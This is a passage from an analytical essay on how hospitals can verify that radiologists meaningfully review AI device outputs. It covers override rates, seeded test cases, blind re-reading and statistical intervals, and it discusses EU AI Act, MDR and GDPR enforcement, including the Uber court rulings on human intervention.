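| Real-time | Reporting radiologists | Every case | Ignore or override the output, seek a second opinion, alert the clinical team |
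| Systemic | Senior radiologists, safety staff, system designers | Weekly or monthly, and after incidents or updates | Restrict or suspend the software, change protocols, have the model retrained |
| Compliance | Compliance officers, regulators, accreditation bodies | At periodic audits and after serious incidents | Order corrections, restrict use, withdraw certification |

One person may fill several of these roles, so it is important to write down names. When the framework's developers applied it to a hiring system, they found that two designated overseers might each leave a problem to the other. A hospital with one lead radiologist and one deputy should therefore record which of them acts on a given day. *The EU AI Act*, a compliance guide for hospitals by Dennstädt, Hastings and colleagues (2026), describes a fictional cancer centre where a named clinical lead can immediately switch off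 the software's recommendations and leave only the patient's data on the screen.

A radiologist's written authority to overrule an AI means little if using it harms their career. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, gives the example of Robodebt in its *TechDispatch on human oversight of automated decision-making* (2025). Robodebt was an Australian scheme that matched tax and welfare records to issue debt notices. Staff were formally responsible for checking the notices, but many processed them without proper review because managers set targets for volume. A radiology department that ranks its staff by reports signed per hour creates the same incentive. The EDPS also warns against making the overseer a scapegoat. After a missed tumour, the hospital should examine the screen, the workload and the alerts as well as the person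 who signed the report.

The European Union's TechDispatch recommends training reviewers with real examples of the system's failures, because research has found that seeing failures directly can reduce automation bias. AESIA, the Spanish AI agency, wants reviewers to be assessed after the training. It also suggests a "forced error" mode, in which the software is set to produce some wrong outputs in a test environment. In its insulin-pump example, the system proposes an unsuitable dose, and the doctor has to notice, mark it as wrong and enter the right one. This test provides much better evidence than an attendance list, since the Pakistani physicians who followed planted errors had all attended a 20-hour course.

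### Four minutes for each study

Suppose a radiologist has a four-hour session to review 60 studies, an average of four minutes each. If phone calls and questions from colleagues take up 40 minutes, the average falls to three minutes and 20 seconds.

*Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a paper on reviewing AI output in high-stakes fields, states the constraint as

V × L ≤ C,

where V is the number of outputs to review, L the time one proper review takes, and C the reviewer time available. If a proper review takes five minutes, 60 studies need 300 minutes and the session has only 240. The hospital can assign 48 studies, add a radiologist for an hour, or accept that some reviews will be superficial. It can't solve the problem by reminding people to be careful.

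Patent offices provide some evidence of what happens when reviewers have less time. *Flow-by-Flow* cites research on examiners whose promotions gave them less time for each application. They searched less and granted more patents, and the patents they granted were less likely to be valid. Radiologists may respond differently, but it is plausible that less time would make their reviews worse too. The paper also points out that an institution learns mainly from the errors its reviewers catch. If volume doubles and the detection rate stays the same, twice as many errors get through, but the department also sees twice as many successful corrections and may conclude that review is working well.

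L has to come from observation. A hospital could time several radiologists as they read ordinary films and compare them with earlier images, then plan for the slower radiologists, because using the average would leave about half of its staff short of time.

### Viewing time and images opened

An image archive can record when a radiologist opened a study, which images appeared on the screen, and when the radiologist signed the report. These records are most useful for finding reports that a radiologist signed without opening the study. In those cases, an inspector needs no statistics to show that the radiologist did not examine the images.

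Evidence from outside medicine shows that tracking what reviewers look at can be informative. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), an experiment on checking AI-drafted briefs, reviewers corrected the wrong figure in all 20 reviews where they looked up a line that exposed it. All 16 errors that escaped were in reviews where they never looked at such a line. X-rays are harder to check because the evidence of an error may be a faint shadow. In the Nottingham experiment, readers looked at the missed cancers almost as often with AI as without it, yet found far fewer of them with AI. Opening the film is necessary for review, but it doesn't prove that the reader noticed anything.

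Short viewing times are also easy to misread. According to *Changing case Order to Optimise patterns of Performance in mammography Screening (CO-OPS)*, a British trial protocol, breast-screening readers assess two women's mammograms per minute on average. A hospital that treated anything under a minute as careless would therefore wrongly flag most readers in a national screening programme. It would do better to compare each radiologist's viewing times with their usual times for the same kind of examination. If a radiologist who normally takes two minutes signs the last 15 films of a session in ten seconds each, the hospital has reason to ask why.

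Viewing time is easy to fake. A radiologist can leave a film open during a phone call, and if staff learn that the threshold is 60 seconds, many readings will last just over 60 seconds.

Collecting the data takes little effort if the archive already keeps it, but matching it to the AI's log may need work by two suppliers. *Comparative effectiveness of standard vs. AI-assisted PET/CT reading workflow* shows that detailed recording is feasible. The study used screen recordings and time-stamped logs to follow radiologists, though in a training copy of the clinical viewer. European standards may not make such recording a routine feature. In the contents list of the draft logging standard, prEN 18229-1, the only heading about the people involved in review concerns remote biometric identification. A hospital that wants reviewers' actions in the log should require this in the purchase contract.

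### Two reviewers with the same override rate

A hospital can calculate the override rate from only two entries per case, the device's output and the clinician's final decision. AESIA recommends recording both. In the cancer centre that Dennstädt and colleagues describe, the hospital's board receives the rate in a quarterly report.

Suppose that reviewers A and B each see 10,000 cases, and the device is wrong in 400 of them.

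| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs overridden | 300 of 400 | 40 of 400 |
| Correct outputs overridden | 100 of 9,600 | 360 of 9,600 |
| All overrides | 400 | 400 |
| **Override rate** | **4%** | **4%** |
| **Detection rate** | **75%** | **10%** |
| False-override rate | 1.0% | 3.75% |
| Wrong final decisions | 200 | 720 |

The last row adds the errors each reviewer missed to the correct outputs each wrongly changed, assuming that overriding a wrong output always leads to the right answer. Reviewer A halves the number of errors. Reviewer B makes 720 wrong decisions, compared with 400 for the device alone, so patients would have been better off without B's review. The board's report would show no difference between the two reviewers.

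Comparing the override rate with the device's known error rate doesn't help here. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on software security, proposes that comparison as one sign of whether people are really reviewing. It argues that an operator who never overrides a machine that sometimes makes errors is not reviewing. But A and B both override exactly 4% of outputs, the same as the device's error rate, so both would pass.

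An override rate of zero is informative only if the device made enough errors for the reviewer to find. If the device is wrong in 4% of cases, a reviewer who accepted all of 500 outputs has almost certainly missed some errors. But if it is wrong in one case in 400, even a perfect reviewer would have nothing to override in about 37% of runs of 400 cases.

High agreement is just as ambiguous. The European Union's TechDispatch cites an external audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, which found that police officers followed its recommendations in 95% of cases. TechDispatch says this raises questions about whether the officers were exercising their own judgement. A high rate does raise those questions, but it can't answer them, because A and B both agree with the device 96% of the time and A is a good reviewer.

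Reviewers who know the hospital wants more overrides can easily produce them by changing borderline results. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) recommends reading individual cases alongside the correction rate. The rate can't be used to rank reviewers, but it is still worth tracking because doing so takes almost no effort. A sudden change may mean that a software update has altered the outputs or that a new colleague is using the system differently.

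But a hospital rarely knows which 400 outputs were wrong. The other measures are mostly ways to identify the wrong outputs, or to create cases where the hospital already knows whether the output is wrong.

### Written reasons

In the fictional cancer centre, doctors must discuss the software's reasoning only when the software contradicts their initial view. Like many documentation systems, this rule doesn't require doctors to explain why they agree with the software.

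*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that reviewers document their reasons for agreeing with the device as well as for disagreeing. Writing only "Agree with AI" gives no more evidence of engagement than a signature. A useful reason includes something the device did not supply, such as "no change from the 2024 film at the left lung apex", which an auditor can check against the images.

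Radiologists would soon find ways to save time, such as pasting the same reason into every report or having a language model write one. Searching for repeated text would catch pasted reasons but rarely generated ones. Even a radiologist who writes an honest reason may have thought of it only after accepting the mark.

Reasons also take time to give. At 20 seconds each, 60 of them take 20 minutes, or a twelfth of the session. It seems better to require reasons for every override and for a small random share of acceptances. The system should select those acceptances only after the radiologist has decided, so that the radiologist can't know in advance which ones will need an explanation.

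### A first opinion before the device's

If the software hides its mark until the radiologist has recorded a reading, the hospital can see which readings changed afterwards. This shows the device's influence more directly than any other record from ordinary work.

This measure can't show whether the first reading was careful or reveal a lesion that both the radiologist and the software missed. The trial by Everett and colleagues found no clear accuracy benefit from having physicians answer first, so the stronger reason for the measure is the record it leaves.

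*Builder, Defender, Breaker* suggests tracking the share of decisions that have a first opinion and how often that opinion differs from the device's. Both figures are useful, but a reader in a hurry can reach 100% on the first by entering "normal" for every film and then copying the device's answer. This is fairly easy to detect, because that reader's first opinions would almost never include an abnormality, while colleagues with the same mix of patients would record many.

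The time this method adds depends on the job. A radiologist who has to read the whole film anyway loses only a few seconds, but a hospital that bought the software so that people could skip normal films would lose the time saved by skipping them. The method also suits only tasks that are not time-sensitive, for which the European Union's TechDispatch recommends it. TechDispatch also reports that some hospitals encourage radiologists to work this way. Researchers use the method too, as in *Impact of Data Presentation on Physician Performance*, where three radiologists assessed 500 breast ultrasound cases with AI in both a sequential and an independent arrangement.

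### Blind second reading of a sample

A second radiologist can re-read some of the films on which a colleague accepted the device's mark. The European Union's TechDispatch distinguishes sequential review, where the second person checks the first one's decision, from parallel review, where neither knows what the other decided. Parallel review works better here because a radiologist who sees both the device's mark and a colleague's report has two reasons to agree. A third person can settle disagreements.

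British breast screening already has two specialists examine every woman's mammograms separately, and a third reader or a group usually decides if they disagree (*Changing case Order to Optimise patterns of Performance in mammography Screening (CO-OPS)*). Re-reading only a sample takes far less staff time. If a hospital picks 5% of films, a session of 60 produces three to re-read, which takes 12 minutes in total.

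When errors are rare, a sample can easily contain none, so a clean result proves little. *Counting the Bandages* uses the rule that if a random sample of *n* cases contains no errors, one can be about 95% confident that the true error rate is below 3/*n*. The paper's 140 clean briefs therefore put the rate below 2.1%. A hospital with 140 clean re-readings could still have a miss rate of 2%, which is eight times one in 400. To show with the same confidence that fewer than one in 400 accepted films contained a significant miss, it would need about 1,200 clean re-readings. Even then, a film would count as clean if both radiologists overlooked the same lesion.

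The hospital can improve its chances of finding errors by sampling more heavily where they are likely, such as among films with scores just below the threshold or films from a new scanner. This doesn't protect patients whose films aren't sampled. The hospital must also report these results separately, because an error rate from difficult films doesn't apply to all films.

Radiologists can't easily game a blind sample if the computer chooses it after they have signed. But colleagues may be reluctant to find fault with each other, especially in a department of four. Two small hospitals could exchange samples to avoid this.

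### Seeded cases at airports

Adding *seeded cases*, which have known answers, to ordinary work solves the problem of rare errors. Airports have done this for years with threat image projection, which inserts a stored picture of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray image of a passenger's bag. The system records whether the security officer reports it and gives the officer immediate feedback.

EU aviation security rules, which Gibraltar Laws reproduces, have a separate point on threat image projection. In Britain, the Department for Transport publishes an officially approved image library for airport equipment as *Threat image projection (TIP) library software*. Officers in the EU who score below a set threshold must have more training, according to *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025).

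Buser and colleagues analysed about 1.2 million projected images that 728 officers at one European airport saw over four years. The officers also faced 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through security. Officers who did better on the projected images were also more likely to find the real items. But officers found a larger share of the projected images than of the real items, so a score of 90% on the images does not mean that an officer would find 90% of real threats.

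Comparing individual officers required many images. Reliability here means the share of the variation in officers' scores that reflects real differences in skill rather than chance. A reliability of 0.7 is enough for a first indication and required about 100 images per officer when the images were hard enough. Buser and colleagues recommend at least 0.8 for decisions with consequences for the officer, which required 214 images on average. A reliability of 0.9 required 481.

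If the test images are too easy, almost everyone does well and the scores can't be used to compare people. Hofer and Schwaninger (2005), in *Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance*, found this with hand luggage, where the correlation between officers' scores on odd and even days was still only 0.33 after seven months. For checked luggage, which had harder images, it was 0.70 after one month.

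The checked-luggage system also showed complete bags, some of them harmless, which made it possible to measure false alarms. Among the hand-luggage officers, the rate of alarms on bags without a projected threat ranged from 0% to 19%. A radiology department would likewise need seeded films with correct marks to measure the false-override rate.

### Seeded cases and test sets in breast screening

*If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013) describes the closest medical equivalent, a study at a large American hospital. Over nine months, the researchers added 100 mammograms, 50 with cancer and 50 without, to ordinary breast-screening work. Fourteen radiologists had agreed to take part, and none reported recognising an added case. Six of them later read all 100 cases in one session, knowing that it was a study.

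| | Cancers missed | Healthy cases called abnormal |
|---|---|---|
| During ordinary work | 30% | 20% |
| In the test session | 12% | 27% |

The difference in missed cancers was statistically significant, but the difference in false alarms was not. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe attribute the extra misses mainly to how rare cancer is in ordinary screening. Even with the seeded cases, only about 1% of the mammograms there showed cancer, compared with half in the test session. The two settings differed in other ways too, so rarity may not explain the whole gap. Whatever the cause, a good result in a test session is likely to overstate how well hospital staff review on a normal day.

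Test sessions, however, are far easier to organise. *Personal and Network Dynamics in Performance of Knowledge Workers* describes an Australian set of 60 mammography cases, 20 with cancer and 40 without, which radiologists read on the kind of equipment they use for reporting. Organisers don't need safeguards to keep fictional cases from affecting real patients' care, every reader sees the same cases, and the results are available the same day.

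Neither study specifically measured the review of AI output. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe showed the marks from computer-aided detection, but they chose cases by whether the woman had cancer, not by whether the computer was right. A seeded film tests oversight only if it carries a wrong mark like those the device produces, because planted defects can make reviewers seem to catch more errors than they normally would, as *Counting the Bandages* warns.

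### How much 20 seeded cases can tell

Suppose a radiologist catches 15 of 20 seeded errors. The observed detection rate is 75%, but luck plays a large part in so small a test. The *Wilson interval* gives a range of true rates that are reasonably compatible with the result. For an observed share *p* in *n* cases, its limits are

[ p + z²/2n ± z √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) ] / ( 1 + z²/n ),

with z = 1.96 for 95% confidence. It works better in small samples than the simpler formula often used in opinion polls.

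| Errors caught | Observed rate | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| 15 of 20 | 75% | 53% to 89% |
| 45 of 60 | 75% | 63% to 84% |
| 2 of 20 | 10% | 3% to 30% |

If a radiologist catches 15 of 20 errors in a test, the hospital can't tell whether they catch a little over half of all errors or nearly nine in ten. Tripling the test to 60 errors narrows the range from 36 percentage points to about 21, which is still too wide to distinguish a reviewer who catches 70% of errors from one who catches 80%.

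Twenty cases are too few to rank reviewers, but they are enough to find someone like reviewer B. If the hospital investigates anyone who catches seven or fewer, a reviewer with a true detection rate of 75% would be investigated less than once in 1,000 tests, and one with a true rate of 10% would avoid investigation about as rarely.

Collecting even 20 errors per person takes a long time in ordinary work. The American radiologists each saw about eight seeded cases in nine months, half of them cancers. At that pace, 20 cancers would take almost four years. The European airport projected threats onto 2.9% of bags. At that rate, a 60-film session would include one or two seeded films, and a hospital could collect 20 errors in a few weeks, but the seeded errors would far outnumber the device's real ones. Radiologists would probably become more alert, which is good for patients and is part of the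 reason airports use projection, but the results would then show how reviewers perform when they expect to be tested.

### Keeping seeded cases away from patients

AESIA would allow forced errors only in test environments, because using them in live work could cause a real mistake. That is a decisive reason not to change the output for a real patient. If the film of someone with a tumour were labelled "normal", the radiologist might not notice the error, and no test justifies that risk.

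Adding a fictional patient is less dangerous, but it still needs safeguards. In the American study, the researchers invented names, dates of birth and identification numbers, and blocked the cases from official interpretation. If a radiologist tried to file a final abnormal report, the system revealed that the case was a test. A hospital would also need to keep seeded films out of its billing, its disease statistics and its emergency lists, where four minutes spent on a fictional patient could delay a real one. Somebody on duty has to know which films are seeded, in case a radiologist phones a ward about an urgent finding.

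Radiologists may learn to recognise seeded films because the films have no earlier images or come from an unfamiliar scanner, and may warn each other. Replacing the films regularly helps. Officers' scores at the European airport rose over the four years, perhaps because they became more skilled or because they had come to recognise the pictures.

### Eye tracking

Cameras below the monitor can record where a radiologist looks and for how long. This comes closest to observing the examination, and would be hard to fake for a whole session. The recording can show that a radiologist never looked at the part of the lung containing the lesion, but if they did look, it can't show whether they recognised the lesion and dismissed it.

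In *Measuring reader fatigue in the interpretation of screening digital breast tomosynthesis (DBT)*, researchers set up eye-tracking cameras at breast-screening readers' usual workstations. The readers knew about the tracking, and nearly half of the 40 cases were cancers, so this was a research session rather than routine monitoring. To monitor routine work, a hospital would have to buy and calibrate equipment for every workstation and pay someone to interpret the recordings. Eye tracking makes more sense for a manufacturer studying why people miss its software's errors than for a hospital checking its staff.

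### Staff privacy and fair use of the results

Eye tracking is also the most intrusive measure, since it could reveal that someone is tired or unwell. But even simple logs record when named employees start, pause and slow down. In the EU these records are personal data, so the hospital needs a lawful purpose, a limit on who can see them and a date for deleting them. The American radiologists gave written consent to be tested. A hospital that makes testing compulsory can't rely on consent in the same way, because employees are rarely free to refuse their employer. It should at least announce that it uses seeded cases, without saying when they will appear.

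The small number of images per radiologist is another reason to be cautious with individual scores. Some airports reward or penalise officers for their scores, but they can collect results on hundreds of images per person. A radiology department with only 20 per person cannot fairly base pay or promotion on them. It could report group results to the hospital's management and show individual results only to the radiologist concerned and the oversight lead. Inspectors would normally need only the group results and proof that the hospital acted on poor individual results.

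### A monitoring plan for a small hospital

In a hypothetical hospital, four radiologists report 8,000 chest X-rays a year, spending four minutes on each. The software marks 2,000 of them as normal, about the same share as in the British trial by Storey and colleagues. If it misses something significant in one of every 400 X-rays it marks as normal, it would make about five such errors a year, or roughly one per radiologist. The hospital could learn almost nothing about its reviewers by waiting for so few errors.

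Before switching the software on, the hospital names a lead and a deputy, states in writing that any radiologist may reject a mark and that either the lead or the deputy may stop the software, and limits a four-hour session to 60 films. Dennstädt and colleagues also suggest running 100 old local cases through a new system. This is a sensible way to check whether the software works with the hospital's scanner, but it does not test the radiologists, because 100 cases will probably contain none of the software's rare errors.

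The yearly routine could look like this:

| Task | Amount | Hours a year |
|---|---|---|
| Record a first opinion before the mark appears | 8,000 films, 5 seconds each | 11.1 |
| Check the logs for unopened films and unusual viewing times or override rates | 1 hour a month | 12 |
| Re-read accepted "normal" marks blind | 200 films, 4 minutes each | 13.3 |
| Hold a test session with 20 wrong and 40 correct marks | 4 radiologists, 4 hours each | 16 |
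| Add seeded films to ordinary work, half with wrong marks | 2 a month per radiologist, 4 minutes each | 6.4 |
| Discuss errors, overrides and a few ordinary acceptances | 4 people, 1 hour a quarter | 16 |

This comes to about 75 hours, or 14% of the 533 hours the radiologists spend reading these films. The hospital should count those hours when it decides whether the software saves time. If it can't spare 75 hours, it should keep the log check and the test session, which together take 28 hours and would reveal both unopened films and a reviewer like B. It should leave out seeding in ordinary work until its archive can reliably stop a fictional report from leaving the department.

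The plan needs about 30 films with wrong marks a year, far more than the hospital would get from its own software's errors. The hospital would have to share a collection with other hospitals or get films from the manufacturer, much as British airports use an approved library.

The hospital also has to decide in advance what it will do with the results. It could adopt these rules:

- If anyone signs a film without opening it, the lead talks to that person within a week and has a colleague read the film.
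- If a radiologist catches seven or fewer of the 20 wrong marks in the test session, a colleague re-reads all of that radiologist's accepted "normal" marks until a second test, with new films, gives a better result.
- If two or more radiologists do that badly, the lead suspends the "normal" marks and looks first for a common cause, such as the screen layout or the workload.
- If the blind re-reading finds a significant miss, the hospital contacts the patient's doctor the same day and checks whether the device contributed to it.

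The films seeded into ordinary work are a check on the test session. Over a year they include 48 wrong marks for the whole group. If the radiologists catch 36 of them, the Wilson interval for their catch rate runs from about 61% to 85%. If they catch 90% in the test session but only 60% in ordinary work, the lead should trust the lower figure. The lead should then look at what differs on a normal day, starting with the number of films on the list.

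## Judging the evidence, and whether the law should demand more

In Europe, a notified body can ask for proof of human oversight before a medical AI device goes on sale, a market surveillance authority can ask afterwards, and a court can ask once a patient has been harmed. None of them would learn much from a hospital that kept only signatures. Courts applying data protection law have already had to decide how much such weak evidence proves, and in one case they reached opposite conclusions.

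### Who can ask, and what they would find

Under Annex VII of the AI Act, the notified body can demand further evidence or tests from the manufacturer, and must run adequate tests itself if the manufacturer's are unsatisfactory. It could therefore ask the manufacturer to test how many wrong "normal" marks radiologists catch, although Article 14 does not expressly require such a test. Under the MDR, it must also audit the manufacturer unannounced at least once every five years, but those audits cover manufacturers and their suppliers, not the reading rooms where radiologists use the device.

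The market surveillance authority has wider powers. The AI Act gives it full access to the provider's documentation and to the training and testing data. The EU's general regulation on market surveillance allows unannounced on-site inspections, and the AI Act extends those rules to deployers. The MDR already lets authorities inspect professional users' facilities where necessary.

Courts examine individual cases, usually years after the event. Member states must apply the EU's new Product Liability Directive from 9 December 2026 (Bauer, 2026, *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*). The directive requires manufacturers to disclose evidence and lets courts presume a defect where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. National law still governs negligence claims against hospitals and radiologists. In February 2025, the Commission withdrew a separate directive on AI liability that would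 have eased the problems of proof.

| Who asks | When | What they find if the hospital kept only signatures |
|---|---|---|
| Notified body | Before sale, then at audits of the manufacturer | The manufacturer's own tests and instructions; nothing about the hospital |
| Market surveillance authority | Any time after sale | Names, training certificates, signed reports and the device's logs; no trace of how anyone read the films |
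| Court | After harm | One film, one signed report, and experts who disagree about whether the lesion was visible |

From August 2028, a provider that breaches its duties under Article 16 of the AI Act, or a hospital that breaches Article 26, can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies the lower figure applies, so a software company with a turnover of €10 million risks at most €300,000. The maximum fine for giving an authority misleading information is €7.5 million or 1% of turnover. Each member state decides whether and how far its public bodies can be fined, so public hospitals in different countries could face very different consequences for the same breach. Member states also set the penalties under the MDR.

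Proving a breach is the harder problem. To fine a hospital under Article 26(2), an authority would have to establish that its overseers lacked competence, training, authority or support. Signatures don't show whether they did, so the hospital would probably avoid a fine. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), by contrast, the organisation that handles the data bears the risk of inconclusive evidence, because it must be able to demonstrate that it complies.

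### When data protection law disregards the human

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right, with exceptions such as explicit consent, not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation can avoid the article by having a person take part in the decision, so it may be tempted to add one for show. *Meaningful Human Intervention*, guidance that the Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens) put out for consultation in March 2025, quotes the European guidelines on the article, which address this by requiring oversight that is "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture". The person must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data.

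The Dutch guidance turns this into questions about people, technology, process and governance, such as whether assessors have information that the algorithm lacks, how many cases they handle a day, and what happens to them when they overrule it. It also cites an Austrian ruling that an organisation must train and instruct its assessors so that they do not adopt the algorithm's results uncritically. The authority published the final version that July. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Better decision-making with AI* (2025) is presented as practical help and suggests no minimum review time or rate of corrections.

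The best court test of these ideas involved four Uber drivers whose accounts the company had closed for alleged fraud after software raised the suspicion. Uber argued that a specialised team then investigated each case under internal protocols, and that two employees had to agree before it closed an account. De Clercq's *Amsterdam District Court rules on automated decision-making* reports that the court of first instance accepted this as sufficient evidence of meaningful human intervention.

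On 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal disagreed about three of the four drivers. According to BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, Uber had not explained how its employees influenced those decisions, and the court saw no sign that anyone had contacted the drivers or let them give their side. WageIndicator's *April 2023* adds that the court found nothing to show that the team's work in Kraków was much more than a purely symbolic act. The court also had no examples or figures for cases in which the team had spoken to a driver after a first warning before deciding. The fourth driver lost on this point because Uber had interviewed him before closing his account, which made real human involvement plausible. According to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023), Uber was slow to comply with the ruling, and in October 2023 a court ordered it to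 pay €584,000 in penalties.

The court ruled on the taxi platform Ola the same day, but that case is less useful here because it depended less on what a human checker had done. According to WageIndicator's summary, the drivers wanted information about automated decisions, including a "fraud probability score" and an "earning profile". The court treated such scoring as automated decision-making.

A much larger penalty followed in August 2026, when the Dutch authority fined Uber €824.99 million. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), from the French regulator that received the original complaint, attributes the fine to a *complete absence* of human intervention when the platform suspended drivers for suspected fraud or deactivated them for low ratings. Uber disputes part of this and says it never automated permanent deactivations, according to Euronext's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 966 million*.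 The fine shows that breaching Article 22 can lead to a large penalty, but not how much review is enough when a person is involved.

### How far the Uber ruling carries over to a clinic

The court decided the appeal on evidence about particular cases. Uber had described a protocol, a qualified team and a rule of two, which is roughly what a hospital can produce under Article 26(2). For three drivers, that wasn't enough. If another court took the same approach, a hospital that could show only its policy, training records and a signature would be in much the same position.

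The equivalent of the interview would be evidence of work the software could not have done. A radiologist might have compared the film with one from 2024, phoned the ward, or noted that the patient had lost weight. Such evidence already exists for some patients, but for most of the films the software marks as normal, the radiologist has nothing special to note, so even a careful reading leaves none.

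The comparison has limits. Under Article 22, the question is whether a human took a real part in the decision. The interview answered that question, but it did not show that Uber had reached the right conclusion about the driver. In the Singapore clinic, the treating doctor talks to every patient, which looks like strong evidence of human involvement but doesn't show whether anyone checked the film. A court would also have to accept that marking an X-ray as normal is a "decision" with significant effects, or that the doctor's decision depended mainly on the mark. The second argument follows the SCHUFA ruling on credit scores, which, according to a document of the Staten-Generaal, the Dutch parliament, applies even if a human takes the final step.

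The lesson about the burden of proof applies better to hospitals. In a file published by Officiële Bekendmakingen, the Dutch government's official gazette, the same regulator worried that the tax authority did not always have meaningful human intervention after an algorithm had selected someone, or could not yet demonstrate it. Outsiders would find it hard to tell which was the case. The AI Act would be much easier to enforce against hospitals if it also required them to demonstrate that review takes place.

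### The case for a flexible standard

One view is that the law should say little more than it does now. Overseeing a program that outlines a tumour for radiotherapy is very different from overseeing one that sorts a worklist, and a rule precise enough for one would not suit the other. The Dutch guidance takes this position on time. It says that an intervention is less meaningful when the assessor has less time, but that no single amount is ideal because it depends on the context. If legislators set a number in 2026, it would also apply to devices that nobody has designed yet.

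This is a good argument against writing "two minutes per film" into a regulation, but a weaker one against requiring evidence. The two Uber courts applied the same flexible standard to the same company's account of its procedure and reached opposite results, so a hospital that wants to comply could not be sure in advance how a court would rule.

The law can leave targets for oversight flexible and still be strict about what must be recorded. The European Data Protection Supervisor's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026), written for EU institutions, comes close to this. Its questions cover whether the institution has defined indicators such as an error detection rate and an override frequency and reports them to management, whether operators have a maximum workload per shift, and whether someone samples the decision logs, for example 10% of them. It leaves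 the acceptable values open and scales the controls to the risk. But it is a self-assessment tool and, by its own disclaimer, is not meant as a formal test of compliance, so an institution that meets none of its items has not broken a rule for that reason alone.

### The case for measured performance

The opposing view is that any rule that doesn't require measured results rewards signatures rather than effective oversight. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) calls the outcome "fictional human oversight", in which the reviewer is formally in charge but has no practical capacity for independent judgement. It proposes replacing nominal claims that a human is in the loop with explicit tests of the reviewer's capacity.

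Bauer argues from economics that a system's output doesn't show whether someone is able to oversee it. This ability decays when the system is good, because a reviewer who is rarely needed gets little practice. Regulators can verify it no better than customers can, because both see only procedures, such as an appointment or a training course, which are a poor proxy for it. Bauer cites an experiment by Wang and colleagues in which 40 clinicians looked for torn knee ligaments on MRI scans. Automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors they made with AI assistance, though all 40 presumably looked well qualified on paper.

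The test in the Uber case was whether the employees *influenced* the decision. EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) sets a higher standard, defining meaningful oversight as active involvement that improves the quality of the decisions. The invented reviewer B, 360 of whose 400 overrides changed correct outputs, influenced decisions and could give a court 400 examples, yet left patients worse off. Only measuring results can show whether a reviewer improves decisions or merely influences them.

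Turning a measurement into a legal passing score is difficult. Suppose the law required radiologists to catch 90% of wrong marks, and tested each with 20 of them. If the cases are independent, a radiologist whose true rate is exactly 90% would catch fewer than 18, and so fail, about 32% of the time. A radiologist whose true rate is 75% would pass about 9% of the time. Pooling the results of four radiologists with true rates of 90% would not solve the problem, because together they would fall short of the required 72 out of 80 about 41% of the time.

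A threshold for *investigation* works much better. If inspectors investigate any department that catches 64 or fewer of the 80, they will visit a department with a true detection rate of 90% after about 1 in 200 tests, and one with a true rate of 75% after nearly 9 in 10. The real figures would be somewhat worse, because colleagues who read the same films tend to miss the same lesions. The law could require hospitals to measure performance, report it and act on bad results, without making any single score an offence. This would be less than a full performance requirement, but much more than Article 26 now requires.

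### The case for holding the institution responsible

Ben Green, a scholar of algorithms in government, thinks both views expect too much of the individual reviewer. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Green examined 41 such policies and concluded that people are mostly unable to do what the policies ask and, worse, that the policies lend legitimacy to faulty algorithms, because an agency can point to the human whenever someone objects. Green proposes that an agency first be required to justify using the algorithm at all and show empirical evidence that its proposed form of oversight works. The public could then review that justification, and a democratic body would have to approve it before the agency could go ahead.

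The Dutch guidance reports a related warning that Green and the researcher Ben Wagner gave at a 2024 conference. They said human intervention can make scapegoats of assessors and can also be a superficial fix for a process that was already broken. The authority concludes that responsibility should not lie with the assessor alone. *Keeping an Eye on AI* takes a similar position on design, judging its layers of oversight by whether they reduce the frequency and severity of harm, including harm that the human intervention itself introduces.

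This is attractive for medical devices because the people who set the threshold, the workload and the screen layout are not the ones who sign the reports. It would also fill a gap, because a notified body examines the manufacturer's case for the product, but nobody outside the hospital examines the hospital's case for using it with four radiologists and 60 films a session.

The institutional view has two weaknesses. First, Green wrote about governments, where a vote on an algorithm that cuts people's benefits makes sense. It is less clear who should vote on a hospital's X-ray software, and a hospital board with some patient representatives is a weak form of democratic control. Second, an institution can write empty justifications, just as a radiologist can sign reports without properly reviewing them. Green's demand for empirical evidence that the oversight works would prevent this, and for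 a reading room that evidence has to come from tests of how reviewers perform. The institutional view therefore still needs measurement, but it changes who has to answer for the result. I see no good reason why that should be the radiologist rather than the hospital.

### Staff surveillance, cost and gaming

Measurement has its own drawbacks, and staff surveillance may be the most serious. The Dutch guidance warns that monitoring assessors can make them less willing to question the algorithm. It gives the example of Polish job centres, where staff rarely corrected an algorithm's profiles of jobseekers. A handbook told them that the system recorded every change they made, and a trainer warned them that the ministry would check and that they would have to explain themselves.

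The Polish system recorded only disagreement, which made agreeing the safer choice. A hospital that logs only overrides creates the same incentive. Staff have much less reason to go along with the software if the hospital also reviews a random sample of the recommendations they accept, and shows individual results only to the person concerned.

The burden of checking is greatest for small hospitals. In the hypothetical hospital with four radiologists, the log check and one yearly test session took 28 hours, about 5% of the time spent reading the films. That seems manageable, but assembling the test films would not be if each hospital had to do it alone. A law that required testing would need to provide a shared set of films or require manufacturers to supply one.

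Gaming gets worse as more depends on the score. Radiologists who could lose pay over a result have a strong incentive to share information about the test films. This is another argument for using results to trigger an investigation, though a hospital may still want to game the test to avoid one.

### Records that end up in court

Clinicians may fear that better records will be used against them, and research with mock jurors gives that fear some support. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which more than 1,300 members of the public judged a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or a chest abnormality. Some heard nothing about AI, and the others heard one of four versions in which the radiologist had used it.

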